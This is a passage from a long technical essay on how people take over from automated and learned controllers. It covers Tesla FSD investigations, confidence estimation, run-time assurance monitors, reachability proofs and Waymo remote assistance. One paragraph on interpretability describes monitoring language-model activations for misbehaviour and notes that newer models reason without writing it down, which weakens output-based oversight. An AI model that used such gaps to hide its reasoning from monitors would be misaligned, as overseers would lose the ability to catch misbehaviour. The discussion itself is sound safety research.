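Varied training has the best experimental support of these replies, but instructors cannot include every possible failure, as Fletcher (2017) notes in a review for the UK aviation authority. They can instead choose failures that teach a general principle, such as the effect of uneven thrust at low speed. Some practice runs should also begin before the takeover, so that people have to notice the problem and decide to act.

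Simulators also limit training. US rules required airlines to add full stall training by March 2019, but simulator makers often lacked the data to model how an aircraft behaves in a stall, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Practice with an inaccurate model may teach pilots the wrong response. The further a state is from normal operation, the less data designers usually have about it, and the more useful it is to teach people to recover early.

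### How much a standard state can still help

The objection is correct that practising the standard takeover cannot remove most of the risk if the dangerous takeovers begin elsewhere. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 takeovers begin in the manageable range, and one in 1,000 of those fails. The other 50 begin outside it, and one in five of those fails. About 10 of the 11 failures then come from the 50 unusual takeovers, so perfect performance in the standard case would prevent only about one.

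Suppose a first action brings 40 of those 50 back into the manageable range and leaves the other 10 as dangerous as before. The expected number of failures then falls from 11 to about 3. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why designers should spend part of the training time on returning to the standard state, even if takeovers rarely begin outside it.

The accidents also suggest that people often have a chance to do this. China Airlines 006 was still nearly level a minute before the captain disconnected the autopilot, and Air France 447 was in a normal cruise when its autopilot disconnected. In both cases, the crew lost track of what the aircraft was doing before it became hard to control. Three accidents can't show how often this happens, and some failures, such as a broken wing, leave no standard state to return to. But when people can still control the machine, a familiar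 state gives them something definite to aim for before they know what went wrong.

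## Why learned controllers make the state hard to fix in advance

Apollo's engineers could write a target state into the guidance program because its equations had a place for one. Learned controllers, mostly neural networks, get their behaviour from training on data or by trial and error, and usually have no such place. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how carmakers are replacing separate programs for perception, prediction and planning with end-to-end networks, which turn camera images and other sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), in which one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code.

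FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over whenever the car does something wrong. Millions of cars can run it, and much of the public evidence about takeovers from end-to-end networks comes from it.

### What each controller carries

The tank's controller stores one number, the running total I. Engineers can display it on a panel and reset it easily, because it is the only unknown in u = Ke + I.

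Apollo's descent program used more numbers, but each had a name. Anyone who read the target position, velocity, acceleration and time could say where the module should be at the end of the phase.

A neural policy computes its action as

a = policy(o, h)

where o is the latest observation, such as a set of camera images, and h is the internal state. In a large network, h can consist of thousands of activations, the values that its units hold at that moment. Training determines how the activations affect one another but gives none of them an assigned meaning.

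This makes the reset from the tank example much harder. A driving network has two outputs, steering and acceleration. Matching both to the driver's inputs gives two equations, but a network with 1,000 activations has 1,000 unknowns. Many internal states therefore produce the same command now and different commands later.

For example, suppose the steering command is h₁ + h₂, and at every step h₁ doubles and h₂ halves:

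| Step | Command if h starts at (0, 0) | Command if h starts at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.75 |

At step 0, someone who sees only the command cannot tell the car that will go straight from the car that is about to turn. With two activations, an engineer could read h and work out the later commands by hand. With thousands, a computer can run the network forward, but it also has to predict the camera images the network will receive. Some networks take several seconds of past images as input instead of carrying h forward. The same ambiguity arises with them, because two cars with identical current images may have different past images.

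### No target state

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. In the first, the network learns to copy the steering and acceleration of competent human drivers. In the second, it practises rare and dangerous situations, often in simulation, and receives rewards for results such as larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer interventions. Neither stage has to specify a handover state. The car may still reach its motorway exit in much the same way each time if the drivers it copied did so, but the designers find this out by measuring it after training.

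Copying people also gives no guarantee that errors fade. Klumpp's guidance equation shrinks any small position error at a known rate. A network that copies careful drivers learns little about returning from the edge of the lane, because careful drivers are rarely there. Suppose the network has a small chance ε of making a mistake at each step, and after a mistake it stays lost for the rest of a journey of T steps. The expected number of bad steps is then about

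εT²/2

With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, that is 5 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if the network corrected each mistake immediately. The second stage of training reduces this problem because the network practises from states its own mistakes have produced. How much it helps depends on how realistic the simulator is and which rewards are chosen.

A network may also switch abruptly between two kinds of behaviour. Suppose it stays behind a lorry when the gap is 61 metres and overtakes when the gap is 59. Half the handovers might then happen in the right-hand lane and half in the left. The average position would be on the line between the lanes, where no handover happened, so the covariance calculation that Apollo's planners used would give a misleading answer. A hand-written program can switch abruptly too, but an engineer can find the threshold in its code.

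Many learned systems produce an explicit plan. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) recorded planned speeds and target accelerations from cars running openpilot, a driver-assistance program. Such a plan helps a designer predict the next few seconds. But the system keeps recalculating the plan, which usually does not reach far enough ahead to specify a handover a minute away.

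### Intentions that the driver cannot read

In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas. The agency's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The two most common types were running a red light and entering a lane of oncoming traffic. By December the agency was investigating 62 complaints, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026).

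Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction. A driver who has just watched the car stop at a red light has good reason to believe it has detected the light.

Suppose the car then pulls away at 2 m/s², and the driver can brake at 6 m/s². A driver who reacts after 1 second stops the car after 1.3 metres, but one who takes 2.5 seconds stops it after 8.3 metres, probably in the path of crossing traffic. The driver is legally responsible in both cases. NHTSA is therefore asking whether some of FSD's unexpected actions prevent the supervision that the system depends on.

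Drivers can also misread a correct action by the car. If the car brakes for a child the driver hasn't seen, the driver may take the braking for a false alarm and press the accelerator. The commander of the lunar module knew which program was running and what it was meant to do. A display of the car's planned path would give a driver some of the same information, as long as the plan doesn't change just after the driver looks at it.

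These complaints and crash reports show takeovers that the car did not request and whose timing depended on an event the driver did not expect. They do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many red lights FSD handled correctly.

Wang and Zhou's dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They analyzed 6,206 of these and left out the rest, mostly because the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction. In 65.6% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began doing so before the system switched off, so the driver chose the handover state rather than the designer.

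The state at handover was often still getting worse. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Time-to-collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s has 6 seconds. In 78.5% of these takeovers, the shortest time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, time-to-collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

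A car that is already closing a gap keeps closing it until the brakes take effect, so this does not mean that drivers made matters worse. About two-thirds of the recordings come from carmakers' own systems, which may not be end-to-end networks, so the figures apply to driver-supervised automation in general. A designer can still use them to estimate the arrival range when people take over without being asked.

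### Warnings that come too late

An alert can sound before the tank's valve is fully open or an autopilot's control wheel reaches its limit. A driving network has no comparable limit, and it still produces steering commands of ordinary size when glare blinds its cameras.

Tesla has a separate program that is supposed to detect when conditions impair the cameras. A second NHTSA investigation, upgraded in March 2026, examines whether this program works. According to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these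 FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began to update the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated versions. It has added six more recent incidents to the inquiry, which now covers about 3.2 million cars.

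Camera failures are hard for the detector to catch because it relies on images from the same cameras. An image in which glare hides a stationary car can look much like an image of an empty road. A different type of sensor, such as radar, would let the system check the image against other data, but Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021.

### Predicting failure from confidence

Designers could instead ask the network how sure it is. A network that chooses between options, such as "the light is red" and "the light is green", usually turns its scores into probabilities. With two options and a score difference of z, the probability of the preferred option is

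1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A difference of 2 between the two scores gives 88% confidence, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. In ReLU networks, a common type, the scores grow roughly in proportion to the distance from the training data once an input is far enough away. A very strange input can therefore produce a large score difference and near-certainty. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved this in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*.

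Real inputs are rarely that extreme, but confidence becomes less reliable well before that point. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested several methods for estimating confidence on data that differed more and more from the training data, such as increasingly blurred images. Accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates both fell, and methods that gave good estimates on familiar data did not reliably do so on unfamiliar data. These tests used classifiers, not driving policies, and a policy that outputs a single steering angle may give no confidence figure.

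The best method in most of their tests was to train several networks separately and compare them. The training data make the networks agree in familiar situations, but they can differ elsewhere, so disagreement is a warning that the situation may be unfamiliar. The warning is less reliable when all the networks have the same blind spot. For example, if glare has removed the stationary car from the image, five networks may all classify the road as empty.

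Unfamiliar situations are also not the same as dangerous ones. A car painted like a zebra may look unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to drive behind. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one ordinary junction in Joppa, Maryland, where a detector of unusual images would probably not have flagged anything.

### Predicting when drivers will take over

Another approach is to learn from past takeovers. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did just after taking over, then applied it to the moments before takeover. The model depends mainly on looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s, so looming is 0.17 per second. If the automation does nothing for a second, looming rises to 0.20. If a human driver would have slowed the car by 2 m/s in that second, looming would have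 fallen to about 0.12, so the excess under automation is 0.08.

A larger excess was associated with a takeover soon afterwards. The calculation is useful because it treats the controller as a black box and needs only the speeds and the gap. But it covers only car-following and needs a correct measurement of the vehicle ahead, so it could not have been done in the crashes where FSD had not detected that vehicle.

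A takeover is also an imperfect label for a failure. Tesla now asks drivers who take over to choose a reason, and by May 2026 the choices were preference, comfort, critical and navigation. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) gives the example of an owner who takes over to back into a parking space for charging and usually picks "preference", although the car has done nothing wrong. Missed failures matter more for safety. If Full Self-Driving fails and the driver does not react, there may be no takeover to record.

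Even a good predictor would produce many false alarms, because failures are rare. Suppose the controller fails once in 1,000 minutes of driving. A predictor catches 90% of these failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. The share of alarms that precede a real failure is

0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 8%

The driver would hear an alarm about every hour and a half, and 11 out of 12 alarms would be false. Raising the threshold involves the same trade-off as it does for autopilot alerts.

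Some research on takeover prediction forecasts the person's performance instead. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models drivers who misjudge distances, react strongly to looming and act after a delay. The program updates its estimate of these limits while the driver steers and brakes. In a study with 41 people, it identified more of the hazardous takeovers than versions that did not adapt, and identified them earlier. It could help determine when a car should assist someone who has just taken over, but it cannot warn that person that the controller is about to fail.

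### Practice that goes out of date

An engineer who raises K by 10% in the tank controller knows how the response to every error will change. Retraining a network alters many of its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Each weight can affect the car's behavior in many situations, so training on one kind of junction may also change how the car behaves at others. Carmakers test for such changes before release, but they can find them only in the situations they test.

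Makers routinely retrain the networks in such cars. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a cycle in which the maker collects difficult cases from customers' cars, trains the network on them and sends out the new version. This can make the car safer. For example, NHTSA understands that Tesla has dealt with the problem at the junction in Joppa. But after an update, what drivers have learned about where their car makes mistakes is out of date, and so is any software model of how the driver responds. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, warns that a driver profile built over familiar trips may mislead both the driver and the car after the car's abilities change.

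The maker can measure a new arrival range much faster than drivers can learn it. If 70,000 drivers each take over once a day, the fleet needs about an hour to produce the 3,000 takeovers required to check a failure rate of one in 1,000. A driver who takes over once every working day gets about 20 takeovers a month. If the maker updates the network every month, the driver may never practise with one version for long.

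### Whether opacity is the cause

Designers can measure where a learned controller leaves the machine without being able to read its network, so the network's opacity doesn't fully explain why the state is hard to fix in advance. They can let a car drive to the same exit thousands of times, record its speed, lane and gap at each handover, and plot the range. Instructors learn about pilots in the same way, by testing them.

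Tesla reports that FSD passed 98% of more than 230,000 such scenario tests in several countries (*Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa*, 2026). If the tests were independent, chance would shift the pass rate by no more than about 0.06 percentage points. The rate stayed above 98% in rain and fog, which suggests that bad weather does not reliably make FSD fail.

But a pass rate of 98% leaves about 4,600 failed tests. Whether a standard takeover is possible depends on what happened in those tests, such as whether the car stopped too far from a line or drove towards oncoming traffic. Tesla also reports that accidents are 4.1 times less likely with FSD than in manual driving, measured over 100 million kilometres on EU roads. That figure describes the network and an attentive driver together, so it could be correct even if drivers often had to intervene to prevent accidents, as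 long as they usually succeeded.

Sampling works badly for rare conditions. If a particular combination of low sun, dust and a stationary car occurs on one trip in 100,000, then it will occur on only about two of 230,000 randomly chosen trips on average, and there is a 10% chance that it occurs on none of them. Designers can stage combinations deliberately, but they may not think of the important one.

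A sample also applies only to the surroundings it came from, so thousands of good handovers on Dutch motorways are weak evidence about a junction in Maryland. With Klumpp's equation, an engineer can calculate the effect of an untested small error, because the same formula holds for all small errors. But testing a network at two points may reveal little about its behaviour between them.

The most serious problem is that failures gather in the situations where people take over. Suppose 1% of trips involve strong glare. The controller misses its planned state on 20% of those trips and on 0.1% of the others. Drivers take over unexpectedly on 50% of the trips with glare and 1% of the others. For simplicity, assume that within each group, takeovers are no more common on trips where the controller misses its state:

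| | Share in glare | Planned state missed |
|---|---|---|
| All trips | 1% | 0.3% |
| Trips with an unexpected takeover | 34% | 6.8% |

A designer who averaged over all trips would underestimate the problem by a factor of about 23.

A crash in October 2026 may be an example of such an unusual scene. Just before midnight, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares closing a motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

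Records of real crashes could fill some of the gaps in testing, but they are incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. A 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office says that Tesla reportedly received no data from several fatal crashes, so its statistics may undercount some of the worst cases. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems was reportedly active. The public versions of the federal reports are redacted, so outsiders can't easily tell what state the driver had to take over from.

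Opacity is therefore only part of the explanation. It matters most when designers have to predict behaviour they have not sampled. The missing target state is a separate problem, because an unreadable network could still reach the same state every time. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from the variety of traffic, which also causes problems for readable programs. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that engineers spent years adding rules for rare situations to hand-written driving systems and could never cover them all. Apollo 14's guidance was completely readable, but it still steered towards the wrong spot because of an error in its map data.

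### How far interpretability can help

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's activations and weights do. If they succeeded with a driving network, designers could check how it would behave in glare before a crash revealed it, and a display could show what the network was about to do. But most recent progress has been with language models.

Even there, a complete account is some way off. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for signs of misbehaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less.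 The team does not yet consider its monitoring tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One newer method translates activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes training two models together, one that writes a description of an activation and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the match, the more information the description must contain. A similar tool for a driving network might describe an activation as "preparing to move left". But a close match does not prove that the description is true in the ordinary sense of the words. Reading it also takes time, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres every second.

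Other researchers are more hopeful about understanding the networks themselves. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* discusses work by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In a preliminary audit of one language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main function. Zvi considers the result important but does not think it means researchers will soon solve interpretability.

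Knowing what each neuron does would also not be enough to predict the network's behaviour, because that depends on how the neurons interact. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that look important in the weights but are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, two components may have a strong connection but never be active together on real data. An engineer who assumed such a connection mattered would predict behaviour that never occurs. The model in the paper has a single layer and is far smaller than any network that drives a car.

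For now, interpretability is more likely to help engineers investigate a failure, or to provide another warning signal, than to help them predict the car's state when a driving network hands over control.

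## Giving a learned controller a standard handover state

Designers do not have to understand a network to control where it leaves the machine. They can stop it while a simpler controller can still cope, and let that controller reach the handover state:

1. The learned controller runs the machine while a monitor checks the machine's state many times a second.
2. At each check, the monitor calculates whether a backup controller could still bring the machine to a stop, a hover or another steady state after the network's next command.
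3. If it could not, the monitor blocks the command and switches to the backup controller.
4. The backup controller reaches the steady state and holds the machine there.
5. A person takes over.

Run-time assurance is the engineering term for the monitoring and switching. The Simplex architecture is the version that switches completely from one controller to the other. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it as a high-performance but unverified controller paired with a simple backup that engineers can verify.

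The unverified controller can also be a person, as in a case that Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe in a tutorial on run-time assurance. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system always makes the same manoeuvre, so pilots get the aircraft back with its wings level and its path clear of the ground.

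Suppose B is the set of states from which the backup controller works, and G is the set of states in which it finishes. The monitor has to switch while the machine is still in B, and the person has to be able to manage every state in G:

G ⊆ M

The arrival range is then G, however strangely the network behaved beforehand. Designers can calculate or test G without knowing anything about the network.

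### The ASTM standard

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out this arrangement for drones. It requires four trusted parts around the unverified function: an input manager that checks the sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch, and at least one recovery function (the backup controller). Switching between controllers must not cause harmful jumps, so bumpless transfer matters here too.

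The arrangement protects the aircraft only when the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can handle it. If a drone's backup controller can hover in winds up to 12 m/s but its wind sensor is reliable only up to 10 m/s, the protection ends at 10 m/s. The standard does not allow the drone to fly under this arrangement outside those limits.

The ASTM standard allows a person to act as the recovery function. But a recovery function has to be available when the monitor selects it, and a person who is doing something else may need ten seconds or more to take over. The standard also allows switching from one recovery function to another, so designers can use an automatic hover first and a person second.

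### Calculating when to switch

Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading straight for a wall. A car that is two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but nothing can now prevent the crash. At speed v, with brakes that slow the car by b, the monitor has to switch before the distance to the wall falls to

v² / 2b

A real monitor needs more room than this. Suppose it checks the car every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to work. In the worst case, the network accelerates towards the wall for that whole time. If τ is the total delay, a is the greatest acceleration and s is the largest error in the measured distance, the switching distance is

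d = vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/2b + s

The table uses a delay of 0.4 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 4 m/s² and a measurement error of 1 metre:

| Speed (m/s) | Braking distance alone (m) | Switching distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 19.7 |
| 20 | 50.0 | 63.2 |
| 30 | 112.5 | 131.7 |

If the network holds a steady 20 m/s until the monitor switches, the car stops between 0 and about 8 metres from the wall. A designer who wants a gap of at least 5 metres adds 5 metres to every switching distance. The person then takes over a stationary car with between 5 and about 13 metres in front of it, which is a narrow arrival range.

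The result depends on the assumed braking. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the monitor still switches at 63.2 metres. With the longest delay, the car then hits the wall at about 10 m/s (36 km/h), even if the distance reading is correct. The monitor therefore has to be set for the most slippery road the car may drive on, or measure the grip while the car drives.

Few machines have a boundary this simple. Instead of working out the whole boundary in advance, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the current state at every check, and let the network continue only if the simulated machine stays safe. This takes more computing and depends on an accurate simulation. Some recent designs don't need a backup controller that engineers have verified beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues,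 2021) describes one that checks the backup controller's commands while the machine runs and uses them only if they pass. In the paper's case study, neural networks provably kept simulated F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

### Choosing where the machine waits

While waiting, a car can stop and a drone can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle. A spacecraft can wait in an orbit that loops around its target. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) uses these loops as parking orbits because a craft can stay on one without using fuel. In the paper's design, if a human operator pauses an approach to investigate odd behaviour, the backup controller flies the craft to the nearest loop.

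The Clohessy–Wiltshire equations give one such loop in low Earth orbit that is 200 metres high and 400 metres long, centred on the target. The craft completes the loop in 102 minutes, moving at 0.1 to 0.2 m/s and staying at least 100 metres from the target. The person therefore takes over a slow, predictable craft, but it may be on any side of the target, in sunlight or in shadow. If they have trained for only one starting position, they may have to wait more than an hour for the craft to reach it.

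The switch should also stay on the backup controller once that controller has taken over. Hobbs and colleagues call this a latched system, which returns to the main controller only after a release condition is met, such as an operator's decision. Without a latch, the network could resume control just as the person takes the controls.

### Docking experiments with neural controllers

The largest of these docking studies is Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, which trained 880 neural controllers, most of them to steer a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft. The craft started at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target, and succeeded if it came within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. A successful run therefore ended before contact, in a state from which a person might take over.

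Some of the controllers trained with run-time assurance, which overrode any command that would break a speed limit. The limit fell as the craft got closer. In some set-ups, the network also lost a little reward each time the system intervened. The researchers trained ten networks for each set-up and tested each of them 100 times with run-time assurance on and 100 times with it off. These are the results for one training algorithm and one type of Simplex switch:

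| Task and training | Success with it on | Success with it off |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, penalty | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, many of the networks had come to depend on run-time assurance. It had kept their unsafe commands from taking effect during training, so the training did little to discourage those commands. Hamilton and colleagues found that this dependence was partly a matter of chance, because it could develop in one network and not in another with the same training set-up. Across all the experiments, the most reliable method was to train without run-time assurance and penalise the network for breaking a safety limit. A designer who wants the network to provide a second layer of protection should therefore test it with run-time assurance switched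 off.

A craft could also stay within the safety speed limit and still fail the task, because at 20 metres the limit was 0.24 m/s, slightly higher than the task allowed. A craft that kept to the limit but ran out of time could be almost anywhere. To give a person a standard state at handover, the designers would have to add a backup controller that flies the craft to a parking orbit or a holding point.

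These were simulations, but similar controllers have also worked on hardware. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues used a neural controller with run-time assurance to fly drones that imitated the motion of spacecraft.

### Comparison with a planned approach

Apollo's planners chose the path as well as its end, so a person who took over early still found the target in a familiar part of the sky, moving in a familiar way. The designers of a learned docking controller usually specify only the end and a few limits. In one case in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), the craft moved steadily away from its target for many steps before turning back. A pilot who took over halfway would have found the craft going the wrong way for no obvious reason.

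A controller can also plan its path as it flies by predicting the results of different thrusts and choosing the best. *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) compares such a planner, which uses a learned model of the craft's motion, with a conventional learned policy. At ports included in the training data, the planner came within a metre of the port without a collision in 61% of runs, against 36% for the policy. The planner never left the permitted area at any port, whereas the policy left it in 88% of runs at ports on the upper side of the target. Reducing the planner's collisions remains an open problem.

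Neither success rate is close to what a crewed station would need. Docking is well understood, so conventional guidance to a fixed holding point is the better choice, as with the Progress ship that waited 180 metres from the station. A learned controller could fly the last part, and the ship could retreat to the holding point if necessary. Learned control is more useful where nobody can write down a good path in advance, as in city traffic.

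### Training the policy to finish in a target region

Designers can also train the network itself to end in the handover state. They define a region, such as "within 20 metres and slower than 0.2 m/s", and reward the network for finishing there. Lee and colleagues used a similar reward to make one furniture-assembly skill end where the next could begin.

Networks learn to reach a region quite easily, but they don't always do it safely. Before they built their verified controller, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained docking networks of several sizes and ran each one 4,000 times:

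| Neurons in each of two layers | Runs that reached the target | Runs that stayed within the speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 11% |
| 16 | 100% | 30% |
| 32 | 100% | 5% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 100% | 92% |

Every network in the table reached the target, but larger networks were not always safer. The handover region therefore has to include speed as well as position, and the reward has to cover the whole journey if a person might take over on the way.

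This method suits planned takeovers, such as one before a motorway exit. It helps less when the human takes over before the network has reached its target region. It also doesn't guarantee that the network will reach that region, because training covered only a sample of starting states.

### Proving that the network gets there

Reachability analysis tries to cover every starting state at once. The analyst describes the possible starting states as a set, such as all positions within 10 metres of a point. A program then calculates a set that contains every state the machine could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If the final set lies inside the target region, the machine will arrive there, provided the equations describe it correctly.

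The calculated sets have to be slightly too large to be safe, and the excess can grow. Suppose a craft is 8 to 12 metres from its target and the controller halves the distance at every step. A simple program calculates the range of movements (4 to 6 metres) separately from the range of positions. It then has to allow for a craft at 8 metres that moves 6, although this cannot happen:

| Step | True range (m) | Calculated range (m) |
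|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 |
| 1 | 4 to 6 | 2 to 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | −2 to 7 |
| 3 | 1 to 1.5 | −5.5 to 8 |

The real craft gets closer to the target, but after three steps the program's range of possible positions includes a point 5.5 metres past it. Better programs track how movement depends on position, which slows the growth of this range but does not stop it completely. Larger networks and longer journeys still make the proof harder.

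Published proofs therefore cover small systems. *POLAR-Express* (2023) includes one problem that lasts 30 control steps and a docking problem that lasts 120, but the docking check covers only whether the craft obeys its speed limit, not whether it arrives. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a newer program on 12 problems in which a machine must reach a goal and avoid danger. The program solved two that the best earlier program could not, an aircraft with 12 state variables and a craft's attitude control with 6. Both are among the largest in the set.

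With a certificate, a program can verify the machine without following it step by step. The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state. V must be low at every starting state and high in every unsafe state, and it must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the machine reaches its goal. The program only has to check that this holds for one step from any state. If it does, the machine can never enter an unsafe state and must eventually reach its goal.

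Mandal and colleagues trained a docking controller and its certificate together. Whenever the checking program found a state that broke the rules, they added nearby states to the training data and trained again. A single certificate worked only for starts within 3 metres of the target in each direction. A chain of five controllers, each leading into the region covered by the next, extended this to 11 metres with about 5.7 hours of computing. Burridge's team also chained controllers to extend its ping-pong robot's range, but without a proof.

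Each network in that chain had two layers of 20 neurons. A controller with two layers of 256 neurons was slow to check, and *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* reports that the proof failed for many starting regions. The researchers changed the reward so that the craft flew more directly to its target, which made the controller easier to verify. Designers who want a proof therefore have to plan for it before training.

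Even a successful proof doesn't settle everything about the handover state. The certificate guaranteed only that its value would fall by at least one ten-millionth per step, so it gave no useful limit on how long the craft would take. The proof also assumed two-dimensional motion and perfect sensors. For a network that drives from camera images, an analyst would also need equations for every image the cameras might produce. At present, proving that a small backup controller reaches its stopping state is more practical than proving anything similar about a driving network.

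### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test learned controllers. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). FlightGlobal reports that the two safety pilots on board did not have to intervene during the dogfights. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (February 2026) describes a newer agent for evading missiles, again with test pilots who could switch it off.

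The teams started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. A pilot who waited until then to take over would probably have been too late, so safety in such a pass depends on limits that apply much earlier. A safety pilot is a good backup for an agent that behaves oddly in open sky, where there is time to level the wings.

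The flights are weak evidence about how often a pilot would have to intervene. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same system. Even 21 flights with identical software and no interventions would show only that the rate was below about 13% per flight. An official quoted by ADBR also acknowledged that the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulations.

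### Robotaxis that stop and ask for help

Robotaxis rely heavily on learned software and often have nobody on board who can drive. When a Waymo car's software can't confidently decide what to do, it can send a question to a remote employee, who answers while the car keeps control of its steering and brakes. This makes the handover much easier, because the person makes one decision instead of taking control of a moving vehicle. The person still needs a clear view of the scene, but doesn't need to get used to the steering.

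The system works well when few cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut left about a third of San Francisco without electricity, and Waymo cars stood at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights on. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes request confirmation first, and so many requests came in at once that the replies were slow and the waiting cars added to the congestion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The company suspended its service until the next day.

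A calculation with invented staffing figures shows how quickly this can happen. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Suppose each of 800 cars drives for 100 minutes between questions, each answer takes one person a minute, and 20 people are on duty. On average, about 8 of them are busy. If a power cut makes every car ask after 5 minutes of driving, the 20 people can still answer only 20 cars a minute. Each car then gets an answer once every 40 minutes and spends 34 of those minutes waiting in the road. Designers should therefore plan for the worst event that could affect all the cars at once, not for average demand.

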